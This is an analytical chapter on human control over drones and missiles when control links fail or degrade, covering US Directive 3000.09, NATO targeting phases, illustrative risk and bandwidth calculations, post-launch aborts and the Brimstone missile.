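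The best-known claim that a weapon searched for people and attacked them without a link concerns Libya. In March 2021, a panel of experts reporting to the UN Security Council wrote that forces allied to the Libyan government had pursued convoys and retreating fighters in 2020, using remotely piloted drones or lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

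The passage does not establish that an autonomous drone hunted down people, although many news reports took it as the first such case. It describes what the weapons could do, and the "or" leaves open which kind of weapon made any particular attack. It doesn't identify anyone killed or wounded by a Kargu-2 flying without a link, or explain how the panel knew which mode the operators had used. Wreckage could prove that a Kargu-2 was there, but probably not whether a person had chosen its target. STM, the manufacturer, says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes and has disputed the description of it as fully autonomous, according to Just Security. STM has an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement doesn't prove how anyone used the drone in Libya.

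Evidence about Russia's V2U is also indirect. Ukrainian intelligence said in 2025 that the drone can find, select and attack targets by itself where radio control is impossible. Ukraine had access to wreckage, but it has reason to portray Russian weapons as indiscriminate.

What a weapon does when its link fails can depend as much on the rules for using it as on what it can do. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to decide whether to attack each target. A military could drop that requirement without changing the drones, and an outside observer might see no difference until the link failed.

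### From drifting mines to Directive 3000.09

The idea that a weapon should become harmless when nobody controls it is more than a century old. In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, both navies laid mines that broke loose or drifted into shipping lanes. China, which was neutral, told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that the mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people. The conference's eighth convention banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them. Anchored mines had to become harmless as soon as they broke loose, and torpedoes once they had missed.

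The convention shows how a time limit can restrict a weapon that has no link, although it does not cover drones. A mine drifting at 2 knots travels 3.7 kilometres in an hour. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in just over two minutes. A limit of that length would allow every target lock described above but rule out a long search. It would not protect a person who walks up to the target in the first 20 seconds.

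A century later, the United States wrote a rule specifically about lost links. It appeared in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, which Horowitz's office rewrote in 2023. The rule covered semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and its communications failed or deteriorated, it was not to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. The department kept the clause in a 2017 administrative update.

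The clause was not absolute, because another paragraph of the same directive allowed weapons outside the standard categories if three senior Pentagon officials approved them before development and again before use. A drone that searched for new targets after losing its link could therefore have complied with the policy, but only with those approvals.

The Department of Defense's 2023 version of *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* no longer contains the clause, but another rule has most of the same effect. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from the senior review only if its designers don't intend it to work as an autonomous weapon in any mode. A drone that starts selecting its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it normally still needs the same high-level approval. The exceptions include some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming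 attacks.

The 2023 text is stricter about limits on an attack. In 2012 a weapon had to finish within the time its commander intended, or else stop or "seek" further input from an operator. It must now also stay within the intended area and other constraints, or else stop or "obtain" that input. A weapon that requests input, gets no reply and carries on would clearly break the 2023 rule. If it has lost its link and can no longer keep to its limits, it must stop.

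Losing the link does not by itself trigger this duty. A drone that is still within its time and area limits may continue, and the directive expressly classifies terminal guidance towards an operator-selected target as semi-autonomous. Ukraine's target lock would therefore need no senior review under American policy, however long the drone flew without a pilot. If the lock shifted to a bus and the drone attacked it, the attack would be an "unintended engagement" under the directive. Designers must reduce the risk of such attacks to "acceptable levels", which the directive does not quantify.

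The Pentagon's 2023 announcement, published by ASDNews as *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged. Experts told Breaking Defense that the longer text clarified the process without adding major new limits. That seems a fair description of the approval rules, but a designer now has to work out from definitions and exemptions what a drone may do when its link fails, which the 2012 text stated in one sentence.

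The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued in June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive again within 90 days and to review it every year. The revision was to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version of the directive by early December, though it may have issued one privately. In April it approved a revised targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report republished by Formosa Deportiva. The doctrine says the speed of future war and rivals' progress in AI may require American forces to adopt fully autonomous systems, but it warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. Congress should know if the directive has changed, because the law requires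 the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains.

The directive's 2023 text requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force and sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. A defence official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the 2023 text doesn't say so. The Senate's draft defence bill in June would have put some of the directive's testing rules for autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon could not then have removed those rules by rewriting the directive, the way it removed the clause on lost communications.

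## Human decisions made before launch in deliberate targeting

A force that attacks a fixed target can make most of its decisions before launch. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) argues that the debate on autonomous weapons has neglected these decisions. Ekelhof is a lawyer, and the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research. She took part in targeting courses and wargames and talked with more than fifty practitioners. She cites an estimate that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work.

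NATO divides deliberate targeting into six phases, which overlap in practice.

| Phase | What people decide | Need for a link to the weapon in flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and guidance | What the campaign should achieve and what harm to avoid | None |
| 2. Target development | Whether the target is what it seems, and whether attacking it would be lawful and useful | None |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Which weapon to use and what harm civilians might suffer | None |
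| 4. Commander's decision | Whether to attack, and which unit does it | None |
| 5. Mission planning and execution | Route, timing, limits and a last check of the target | Only for checks and changes after launch |
| 6. Assessment | Whether the attack worked and whom it harmed | Helpful, but a satellite or another aircraft can supply the pictures |

### An attack on a radar site

In an invented example, an enemy air-search radar stands on a hill 200 kilometres from the launch point. The attacker's one-way drone flies at 200 kilometres an hour and loses its control link after 100 kilometres, so nobody can communicate with it during the last half-hour of the flight. A farmhouse lies 400 metres from the radar, and a shepherds' track runs past the fence.

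Before the military process starts, NATO's governments approve broad sets of targets, such as air defences, through the North Atlantic Council. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, turns their aims into tasks. Here the task is to open a gap in the enemy's radar cover for aircraft on a particular night. The commander also sets restrictions on harm to civilians. A clear purpose matters later, because the attack serves no purpose if the aircraft are no longer coming. The U.S. Air Force's doctrine, which Ekelhof quotes, warns that staffs absorbed in their daily routine can slide into "blind target servicing".

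People do most of the checking in the second phase. Analysts study the enemy's air defences as a system to find which parts matter, since destroying the radar would achieve little if another covered the same sky. This can take many months. Staff then vet the file, checking that the intelligence is correct and that the site does what the analysts think it does. They might compare recent images of the antenna with recordings of its transmissions.

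During validation, staff ask whether the attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. They consider what harm civilians might suffer and what would happen if nobody attacked. They also make sure no friendly unit will be near the hill. A board that includes legal and political advisers then discusses the target with the commander, who can approve it, reject it, or suspend it until somebody finds better intelligence.

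Specialists choose the weapon in the third phase. If one drone has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the radar and disabling it, sending two raises the chance to 84 per cent and sending three to about 94 per cent, if the drones fail independently. A cruise missile with a much larger warhead might need only one shot but put the farmhouse at risk. Jamming the radar for one night might be enough. For each option that uses explosives, the staff estimate the harm to civilians from the size of the blast, the nearby buildings and the number of people likely to be there at that hour. Ekelhof stresses that the commander receives only an estimate.

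The commander weighs this estimate against the military advantage, approves the attack and assigns it to a unit, along with any restrictions. The unit then repeats much of the planning in finer detail.

So far, headquarters has approved only a description in a file. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) points out that this approval may come days or weeks before the attack. NATO therefore requires positive identification immediately before an attack, which means the attacker must establish with reasonable certainty that the object is a valid military target. A link to the weapon is most useful for this step, but the drone will be out of contact, so its crew can't identify the target through its camera. They can request a satellite picture shortly before launch and have software on board compare the hill with stored images when the drone arrives.

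Afterwards, a satellite can show whether the antenna has fallen, but it is much harder to tell from above whether anybody died in the farmhouse. Ekelhof notes that finding out may require people on the ground, which is hardly possible 200 kilometres away in enemy territory. The results go back to the commander, who may order another attack.

### Limits in place of live control

The crew can still control some of what the drone does in its last half-hour by loading limits into it before launch.

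| Limit | Setting for the radar attack | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | One model of radar, recognised by its shape and signal | Harm to people beside a real radar |
| Area | Within 200 metres of the surveyed position | Harm to civilians who enter that circle |
| Time window | 3.00 to 3.10 a.m. | Harm to an unusual night-time visitor |
| No-strike list | The farmhouse, and any school, hospital or embassy on the route | Harm at places that nobody has listed |

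A no-strike list names places that the force must not attack. NATO also keeps a restricted list of lawful targets that units may attack only under certain conditions, such as at night or with a small warhead. Planners also need to give the drone an instruction for when it can't keep to its limits, perhaps to crash on a stretch of moor they have chosen.

All of this takes little data. Two coordinates and a radius fit in 80 bits, so a no-strike list of 1,000 places takes 80 kilobits, less than one of CODE's snapshots. The crew can load the list by cable before launch. If a low-data-rate link survives, they can also amend it in flight. Adding one newly discovered shelter would take less data than an abort command.

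*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes recording such limits in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients refuse certain treatments before they become too ill to decide. Commanders, lawyers and engineers would rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could follow them. The directive would then set out which missions the commander permits, the terrain and weather in which the system may operate, how much risk the commander accepts and who is responsible for what.

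Devitt admits that advance care directives have a poor record in medicine. Many studies have failed to link them to better results for patients, partly because illnesses develop in ways nobody planned for. A machine can be made to follow written instructions more easily than doctors and relatives can, but a war is at least as hard to predict as an illness. The radar attack is close to the best case for a directive because few things happen on the hill and the planners can list most of them.

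### How information ages

Limits set before launch are only as good as the information behind them. If civilians arrive at random, on average once every T minutes, the chance that at least one has arrived within t minutes of the last human look is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If somebody comes along the shepherds' track once every two hours on average, the chance of an arrival is about 8 per cent within 10 minutes and 39 per cent within an hour. The drone takes an hour to reach the radar, so after a check at launch there is a 39 per cent chance that somebody arrives before impact. If the last satellite picture was an hour old at launch, the chance rises to 63 per cent. A check when the link fails, half an hour before impact, would reduce it to 22 per cent.

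The answer changes greatly with the place and the hour.

| Place and time | Average gap between arrivals | Chance of an arrival after 10 minutes | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar hill at night | 24 hours | 0.7% | 4% |
| Radar hill by day | 2 hours | 8% | 39% |
| Country bridge by day | 20 minutes | 39% | 95% |
| Office on a town street | 1 minute | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Attacking the hill at night with hour-old information is half as risky for the shepherds as attacking by day with information ten minutes old. Planners can therefore reduce the risk to the shepherds more by choosing the hour of the attack than by having a much better communication link. Choosing the hour doesn't offer the same protection at the office if people live in the street, because civilians are always nearby. In that case, the useful estimate is how many people the blast would reach, which one more arrival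 hardly changes.

Someone who arrives after the last look may also leave before the drone strikes. Suppose that each visit to the hill by day lasts 15 minutes on average. The chance that someone is present is then about 6 per cent ten minutes after a look that showed nobody, and about 12 per cent after an hour, where it stays however long the planners wait. After an hour, the last picture is almost no help in judging whether a passing shepherd is there, and a record of how often shepherds come is just as useful. A recent picture matters more for lasting changes, such as a family moving into an empty farmhouse, because the chance that one has happened since the picture was taken keeps growing.

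These figures are only illustrations. Real people don't arrive independently of one another. Farmworkers come at the same time each morning, and refugees travel in groups. An earlier attack nearby can empty a place or fill it with people looking for shelter.

A target's military value can also change over time. Ekelhof gives the example of insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre. A week later, they may have moved elsewhere and local people may have returned. The military value of a large fixed radar changes more slowly, and the drone can check whether the radar is still transmitting. But the enemy may have moved the radar and left a transmitting decoy in its place.

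Ekelhof writes that detailed analysis of an enemy's systems takes so long that staffs should ideally begin it in peacetime. Target files prepared that early may be months old when a war starts, but starting late leaves a force without enough targets. Ekelhof reports that NATO members learned in the Balkans in the late 1990s, in Libya in 2011 and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State that prepared targets can easily run out within days or weeks. Staffs then have to work faster or rely on older files.

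A no-strike list can also fail because its information is out of date. On 7 May 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that the intended target was a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency nearby, whose location his officers had got wrong. The databases meant to prevent such a strike still listed the embassy at its previous address. China rejected this explanation. If Tenet's account is correct, the later reviews failed because they relied on the same outdated records, and a live picture of the building would have helped only if somebody had recognised it as the embassy.

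### The dispute over the "wider loop"

Ekelhof concludes that people exercise control throughout the targeting process. Giving one step to a machine therefore doesn't necessarily reduce human control. The Dutch government has defended the stronger "wider loop" position, that commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack.

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that the "wider loop" of human decisions before launch may have some relevance for targets that planners know about and can locate in advance, but find it largely unhelpful for targets of opportunity. Their main objection is that it leaves the weapon with "humanly unrestrained autonomy" after launch. They think this is worst where civilians are present, because the state has a duty to take care of them but its commanders and operators can no longer influence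 what happens to them. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly objected in 2019 that the wider loop did not adequately describe the control humanitarian law requires.

A supporter of the Dutch position can reply that limits on area and time are restraints set by people. This is largely true of the radar attack. The drone may strike only one model of radar, within 200 metres of one point, during ten minutes of one night. Unless it malfunctions, the farmhouse is about as safe as it would be with a pilot in control. But the limits don't change when something new happens. If a shepherd is sheltering against the fence at 3.05 a.m., the drone can kill him while staying within them, whereas a pilot with a clear picture could turn away.

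Wider limits protect people less. Sari distinguishes an attack on one radar that a person has chosen from the use of the Israeli Harpy, which a crew can launch without knowing where any target is. If the planners gave the drone a radius of 10 kilometres instead of 200 metres, it could attack any matching radar within 314 square kilometres. They would then need to know who might be near every place such a radar could be. The Harpy breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting, but this would not protect the children if a mobile radar kept transmitting from a school playground.

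Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that in a deliberate attack, a weapon may select a planned target without live steering if a person then confirms that nothing has changed that could make the attack unlawful. A satellite or a scout could send headquarters the picture needed for this check, so only the short approval message would have to reach the drone. If even that message can't get through, as on the far half of the flight to the radar, a person must give the last confirmation before the link fails.

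At the highest level of their scale of control, a person selects the target and starts the attack. Oddly, the Tomahawk cruise missiles that the United States fired at fixed targets in Iraq in 1991 seem to qualify, although they had no data link and nobody could recall them during flights that could last an hour or more. Whether the approaching weapon counts as autonomous makes no difference to a shepherd beside the fence. The danger to him depends on how recently someone checked the area and how big the warhead is. The objection to the wider loop is therefore much stronger against weapons that choose among objects nobody has examined than against weapons that fly a long way to one particular radar.

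In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) favour moving further away from live control. They argue that continuous high-data-rate links are vulnerable to interference, and that constant supervision sacrifices the speed that forces want from autonomy. They propose that commanders instead state a mission's purpose and let the machine act within it, as many Western armies try to do with junior officers.

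The comparison with a junior officer is weak when civilians are present. A lieutenant who reaches the hill and finds a family sheltering beside the radar can work out that the commander would probably want to know before anyone fires. The drone can do this only if somebody foresaw the situation and gave it software that recognises people. Hepworth and colleagues themselves list mutual trust, a main principle of this style of command, as inapplicable to machines. Their proposal seems reasonable for flights over empty ground, but it doesn't remove the need for tight limits near people.

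### Software in the planning process

If people control an attack mainly by planning it, they lose some of that control when software takes over the planning. Ekelhof makes a similar point when she asks for a debate about autonomous targeting rather than autonomous weapons. A program that suggests which objects to attack can affect the outcome as much as software in the weapon can.

Armed forces have a practical reason to use such programs. When Ekelhof wrote, following the video from a single drone took at least three people, and analysts could process only 10 to 15 per cent of the footage. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to use software to find and label objects in drone video. In the radar example, a program could search hundreds of images and detect that washing has appeared outside the farmhouse. It could also mislabel a civilian weather radar as military, and everyone who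 later handled the file might start from that mistake.

The American military expects to give software a larger role. Bloomberg News reviewed the Pentagon's April 2026 revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which has a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes an expected shift from current systems, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revised doctrine is unclassified but unpublished. When Bloomberg reported on it, the newest public edition was from 2018.

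Without the text, it is hard to know which actions the drafters mean. Little would change if software ordered new pictures of the radar while an analyst watched. If software ordered the attack unless an officer objected, a veto would replace human approval, though planners might have two days to use it instead of ten seconds. In an appendix, the drafters hold commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That statement describes current practice, so it can be true even if the chapter's forecast is accurate.

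The revision also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The school was beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base. The Joint Staff said the revision took several years of work, and it is unclear whether the drafters drew any lessons from the war with Iran.

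Some targeting experts hope that more software will prevent such deaths. A program could compare each target file with public maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review. Such a check, with a current map, might have caught the error in Belgrade before the bombers took off.

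## Human decisions made during the mission in dynamic targeting

Planners can study a radar on a hill for weeks before they attack it. A rocket truck may stop beside a road, fire and drive to cover within a minute, and nobody has prepared a file on it. People then have to decide during the mission whether to attack it, and much of the evidence has to cross the control link.

The U.S. Air Force divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The table applies them to a drone that searches for rocket trucks and a commander at a distant headquarters who decides what it may attack.

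| Step | What happens | What has to cross the link | What a broken link prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | The drone detects a possible target | Drone to headquarters: a short report or one picture | Headquarters doesn't learn of the truck and can't send another aircraft |
| Fix | Staff identify it and establish its exact position | Headquarters to drone: where to look. Drone to headquarters: several pictures or video | No person identifies the truck |
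| Track | The drone keeps it in sight | Drone to headquarters: its position every few seconds | Staff can't tell whether the drone is still following the same truck |
| Target | Staff choose a weapon, check the restrictions and obtain approval | Drone to headquarters: pictures of the surroundings. Headquarters to drone: new restrictions | The drone doesn't learn of a new shelter or a friendly patrol nearby |
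| Engage | Someone confirms that the target is hostile and orders the attack | Headquarters to drone: the order and any abort command. Drone to headquarters: a last picture | Nobody can confirm the target or stop the attack |
| Assess | Staff find out what the attack did | Drone to headquarters: pictures of the result | Headquarters may attack a wreck again, or never learn that civilians died |

Fixing a target usually takes more data than the other steps. Staff try to establish whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type it is and, where possible, what its crew intends to do. When the data rate is low, staff tend to lose the ability to judge intentions first, because this takes more observation than recognising a truck. Staff also estimate how long the target will stay exposed, which limits the time for the other steps.

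Tracking takes very little data as long as the drone's software can follow the truck. If the drone loses it behind a building, staff may have to identify it again or even find it again, so losing sight of it for a few seconds can mean the drone has to send another full set of pictures.

Armed forces differ over when to identify a target. In a reservation to an earlier edition of NATO's doctrine, Italy maintained that in dynamic targeting the attacker makes the positive identification in the fix step. The U.S. Air Force has someone identify the target in that step and confirm again, just before the attack, that it is hostile. A single identification uses less data but is only as reliable as the tracking that follows it. Confirming the identification requires another picture, at a point in the flight where jamming is often strongest.

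The target step can take the longest because it includes legal checks, a check of the no-strike list and an estimate of harm to civilians. Staff do most of this work on their own computers, so a weak link to the drone hardly slows it. But in dynamic targeting they have less time to consider the direction of attack or the fuse setting, and the nearest aircraft may carry an unsuitable weapon. The U.S. Air Force warns that these limits can increase the danger to civilians and friendly troops.

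Some steps can overlap. The crew of an armed aircraft can often identify a target almost as soon as they find it, and may be able to attack without a long approval process. This saves data as well as time, provided the crew has the authority to decide.

### Ten requests over one link

Suppose ten drones each find a rocket truck at the same moment and ask one commander for approval. Each has three snapshots of 12.5 kilobytes to send, and they share a link of 50 kilobits per second, as in the CODE examples. A snapshot is 100 kilobits, so sending them all takes:

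10 drones × 3 snapshots × 100 kilobits ÷ 50 kilobits per second = 60 seconds

The trucks stay in the open for 45 seconds. If the drones share the link equally, every set of pictures finishes arriving 15 seconds after the trucks have gone, and the commander loses all ten targets.

If the drones take turns transmitting, a complete set of pictures arrives every six seconds, and seven sets arrive before the trucks leave. But the commander also needs time to look at the pictures, and the weapon needs time to reach the truck. If each takes ten seconds, the commander has to send an approval within 35 seconds. The commander decides on one truck after 16 seconds and another after 26, but the third decision comes after 36 seconds, one second too late.

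Even an unlimited data rate would allow only one more attack, because the commander would still take 10 seconds to judge each target and so would decide after 10, 20 and 30 seconds. If each judgment took a minute, no link would be fast enough. The force therefore has to change something other than the data rate, and each option puts different people at risk.

| Option | Trucks attacked in time | Attacks a person judged before launch | Who bears most of the risk |
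|---|---|---|---|
| Drones take turns | 2 | 2 | Anyone the other eight trucks can fire at |
| Five drones instead of ten | 2 | 2 | The same people, and five trucks go unseen |
| One picture each, judged in five seconds | 6 | 6 | Civilians whom the single picture doesn't show |
| Most dangerous trucks first | 2 | 2 | Anyone threatened by a truck with a low rank |
| Human veto, with launch after 35 seconds | Up to 10 | 2 | Civilians near the other eight trucks |
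| Five nearer commanders, each with a separate link | 10 | 10 | The commanders, and civilians if they know less than headquarters |
| Criteria set in advance | Up to 10 | 0 | Civilians whom the criteria didn't foresee |

Flying five drones instead of ten does not reduce the number of attacks here, because the commander could judge only two targets in either case. However, it does reduce the information available to troops. A text report of a truck's position takes only 0.03 seconds to send, and troops who know where the truck is can take cover even if nobody attacks it.

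The U.S. Air Force already ranks dynamic targets. The highest rank goes to targets so important or threatening that the overall commander will divert aircraft from other missions to attack them. A similar ranking could be used to determine which drone uses the link first, but software on the drones would have to apply it before anyone had seen the pictures. If the software ranked a truck carrying rockets too low, the commander might not find out until the rockets had landed.

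With the same slow link, the veto lets the drones make up to ten attacks. After 35 seconds the commander has judged two trucks, and the drones attack the other eight because nobody has objected. An official account could correctly say that all ten attacks were subject to a human veto.

With five commanders closer to the drones, a person judges every target and no truck escapes. But the force has to find five qualified people and five communication links, and place the commanders near enough for the links to work. The commanders may also have no lawyer beside them and know less about neighbouring units, so their maps could be missing a friendly patrol that headquarters knows about.

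Criteria set in advance don't require any data to be sent during the attack. The drones might be allowed to attack any rocket truck that has just fired, if it is at least 300 metres from every building on the map. This could work well in a desert, but in farmland a family might have stopped its car beside the truck, and the car would not be on the map. A person still judges each target if a pilot applies the criteria, but if software applies them, the drone is an autonomous weapon by Horowitz's definition.

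Strict control sometimes puts the risk on civilians instead of soldiers. If the trucks are firing at a town, civilians there may be killed when an attack on the trucks comes too late.

### The abort deadline

A commander who approves an attack quickly may hope to stop the weapon if something changes during its flight. There is a point after which this is impossible:

abort deadline = picture delay + human reaction + command delay + turning time

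The result is the number of seconds before impact by which the change has to happen for the operator to be able to prevent the harm. Turning time is how long the weapon takes to move its point of impact far enough away. If that distance is d metres and the weapon can accelerate sideways at a metres per second squared, a simple estimate is:

turning time = √(2d/a)

A small missile that can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, needs 4.5 seconds to shift its landing point by 200 metres. A large bomb turns more slowly and has to land further away because its blast reaches further. It needs 15.5 seconds to move 600 metres at 5 metres per second squared. The other figures in the table are also assumptions.

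| Delay | Small missile, live video | Small missile, one snapshot every two seconds | Large bomb, live video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the operator | 1 s | Up to 4 s | 1 s |
| Operator notices, decides and acts | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Command reaches the weapon | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Weapon turns far enough | 4.5 s | 4.5 s | 15.5 s |
| Abort deadline before impact | 10 s | Up to 13 s | 21 s |

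The snapshots can add as much as three seconds to the delay because somebody may appear just after the camera takes one. The next picture is taken two seconds later and needs another two seconds to send. If ten drones share the link equally, the picture delay can reach 40 seconds and the deadline 49 seconds, which is longer than the flight time of many weapons. With those weapons, the operator then cannot abort in time in response to anything that happens after launch.

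On a street where somebody arrives once a minute on average, the chance of an arrival is about 15 per cent in the bomb's last ten seconds of flight and about 30 per cent in its last 21. Even an operator who makes no mistakes can't prevent harm to those people. Launching from closer doesn't help them, because the last ten seconds are the same however long the flight was.

In the case of the ten rocket trucks, the commander made the third decision one second after the drones launched the missile under the veto rule. The pictures had already arrived, so the commander only had to send the command and the missile had to turn. These two steps take five seconds, and the missile had nine seconds left to fly, so the commander could divert it. But the whole flight lasted only ten seconds, so nobody could save a person who walked up to the truck after launch.

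### Shift cold

In what American crews call a "shift cold", the operator steers a guided weapon already in flight to a different point, usually because civilians or friendly troops have unexpectedly appeared at the target. With a laser-guided weapon, a crew member or a soldier on the ground holds a laser beam on the target and the weapon steers towards the reflected light, so moving the beam moves the point of impact.

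Michael Schmitt and Matthew King, specialists in military law, describe the practice in Just Security. American and allied forces have used it in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and the Israeli air force uses it too. The weapon is in flight for between under 30 seconds and over a minute, and the operator must be able to redirect it during that time. This usually rules out bombs that steer to coordinates stored before release. Planned attacks on buildings usually use such bombs, so fixed targets are often checked more before launch but not at all afterwards.

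The operator also needs live video clear enough to show civilians, which clouds or bandwidth problems can prevent. Someone with enough authority has to know how valuable the target is and who might be hurt at the new point of impact. In dynamic targeting, planners often don't have time to choose a safe alternative point of impact in advance, and in a town there may be none within reach.

In July 2014 the Israeli military published a video that appeared to show such a diversion. According to TheBlaze's *Israeli Missile Diverted Seconds to Impact* (2014), the crew sent a missile away from a suspected militant after seeing civilians enter the area. The military chose which video to publish, so it is evidence that crews can do this, but not of how often they try or fail.

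The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a discussion of aborting after launch when they revised their 2009 doctrine on close air support. The revised doctrine, as quoted by Schmitt and King, calls aborting after launch "a procedure of last resort". It also warns staff not to present the procedure to decision makers as a way to reduce harm to civilians. The warning matters because a commander who counts on being able to divert the weapon may approve an attack that would otherwise look too dangerous.

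Diverting a weapon also raises a legal difficulty. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would cause excessive harm to civilians. But they may not direct attacks at civilian objects, and a diverted missile may have to land on one, such as an empty car park. Schmitt and King answer that a diversion continues the original attack rather than starting a new one, since the aircraft, weapon and crew are the same.

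Adil Haque, a law professor, replies in Just Security's *The “Shift Cold” Military Tactic* that this would excuse too much. An operator who turned a missile away from a tank and towards a popular civilian figure would undoubtedly commit a crime. Haque suggests instead that a diversion made only to spare civilians ends the attack, because it is no longer violence against the enemy. He compares it to a pilot steering a crippled jet away from houses. His explanation seems better, because it depends on why the operator moved the missile, and the operator must still pick the place where it will do least harm.

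Both accounts permit the diversion in the usual case, and both require the operator to consider the people at the new location. A control link therefore has to show that location too, unless somebody checked it before launch. The link also has to be secure. In one of the situations in CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise, enemy forces hack into a missile's network and redirect the missile.

### Brimstone

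Britain designed its Brimstone missile to find targets without human help after launch. According to Defense Media Network's *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, the Royal Air Force wanted fast jets to be able to attack massed Soviet tanks without a crew member holding a laser on each one. The missile used its own radar to find vehicles inside a search area that the crew programmed before launch. It entered service in 2005, long after the Cold War had ended.

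In Afghanistan the radar was of little use because it could recognise a vehicle but not the people in it. Defense Media Network reports that the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact. FlightGlobal reports that the radar-only missile was incompatible with those rules, and that the laser version made it possible to positively identify targets. The rules are not public, so their exact wording is uncertain, but the two accounts agree on why the RAF changed the missile.

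The RAF issued an urgent requirement for a laser seeker for its Brimstone missile in 2007, according to CSIS. FlightGlobal dates the new version's first combat use to Afghanistan in 2008, while the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone* dates the missile's first operational use to 2009. The later date seems more likely for Afghanistan because the Tornado jets that carried the missile arrived there in the summer of 2009.

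The laser gave the crew much better control without a long radio link. The crew member behind the pilot could watch the target on a cockpit screen, hold the laser on it and, if necessary, move the beam away. However, guiding several missiles this way was slow. A missile flying 12 kilometres at 400 metres per second takes 30 seconds, so an aircraft guiding two dozen missiles one after another would need 12 minutes.

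The RAF still used self-guided missiles. When the laser version of Brimstone was new, Flight International reported that most British Brimstones had only the original radar seeker. The laser version also had radar, and in Libya the RAF used that radar to attack without laser guidance. On 15 September 2011, Tornados found a large group of government armoured vehicles near Sebha and fired about two dozen missiles, each of which used radar to steer to a separate vehicle. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *RAF conducts precision strikes over Libya*, called it the first use of this salvo technique in action.

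Crews saw seven or eight vehicles burning afterwards, and the ministry thought the missiles had probably hit more. Its statement does not mention civilians or explain why the rules allowed the salvo. They may have allowed it because a concentration of armoured vehicles is much easier to judge as a group than a pickup truck in an Afghan village. The manufacturer, MBDA, claimed a success rate above 98 per cent for the laser version in Afghanistan and Libya, but it announced this at an arms fair that week, so the figure probably does not cover the salvo.

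The RAF's choice therefore depended on the target and its surroundings, and the same missile allowed both kinds of attack. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018) later advertised both. It lists two modes with laser guidance and one without, and presents the operator's involvement as a way "to meet restrictive rules of engagement". According to a company brochure cited by Business Insider, self-guided Brimstones destroyed three boats inside a set area in a 2013 test and left nearby neutral vessels undamaged. However, the company designed that test, and boats on open water are easier to separate from civilians than cars in a street.

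Ukraine has received Brimstone missiles since 2022 and, as of May 2024, had fired them only from land and sea, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal. Justin Bronk, an air-power analyst, says in RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots* that the first version can search an area its operators assign and destroy the tanks or other vehicles it finds there. Laser guidance from a truck-mounted launcher requires someone else to hold the laser on a distant target, so self-guided attacks are plausible. However, Bronk is describing what the missile can do, and public reports do not make clear which mode Ukrainian crews have used.

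MBDA's *Brimstone* (2023) still lists the self-guided mode and says the missile meets the requirements of Protector, Britain's new remotely piloted aircraft. On a Tornado, the laser operator sat a metre or two behind the pilot. Protector's crew sits on the ground, often beyond the horizon from the aircraft, and needs a satellite link to watch the target until impact. If that link is jammed or slow, the crew loses the control that the RAF added the laser to provide.

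### Giving the decision to someone closer

The U.S. Air Force wants to give the authority to attack to the command post that has the best information and can talk directly to the weapon's operators. The overall commander can delegate this authority to the air commander, who can delegate it to a more junior officer or, for some targets, to an aircrew with conditions attached. For especially sensitive targets, the authority may stay with someone above the overall commander. NATO commanders can delegate the authority to validate targets during the first phase of planning.

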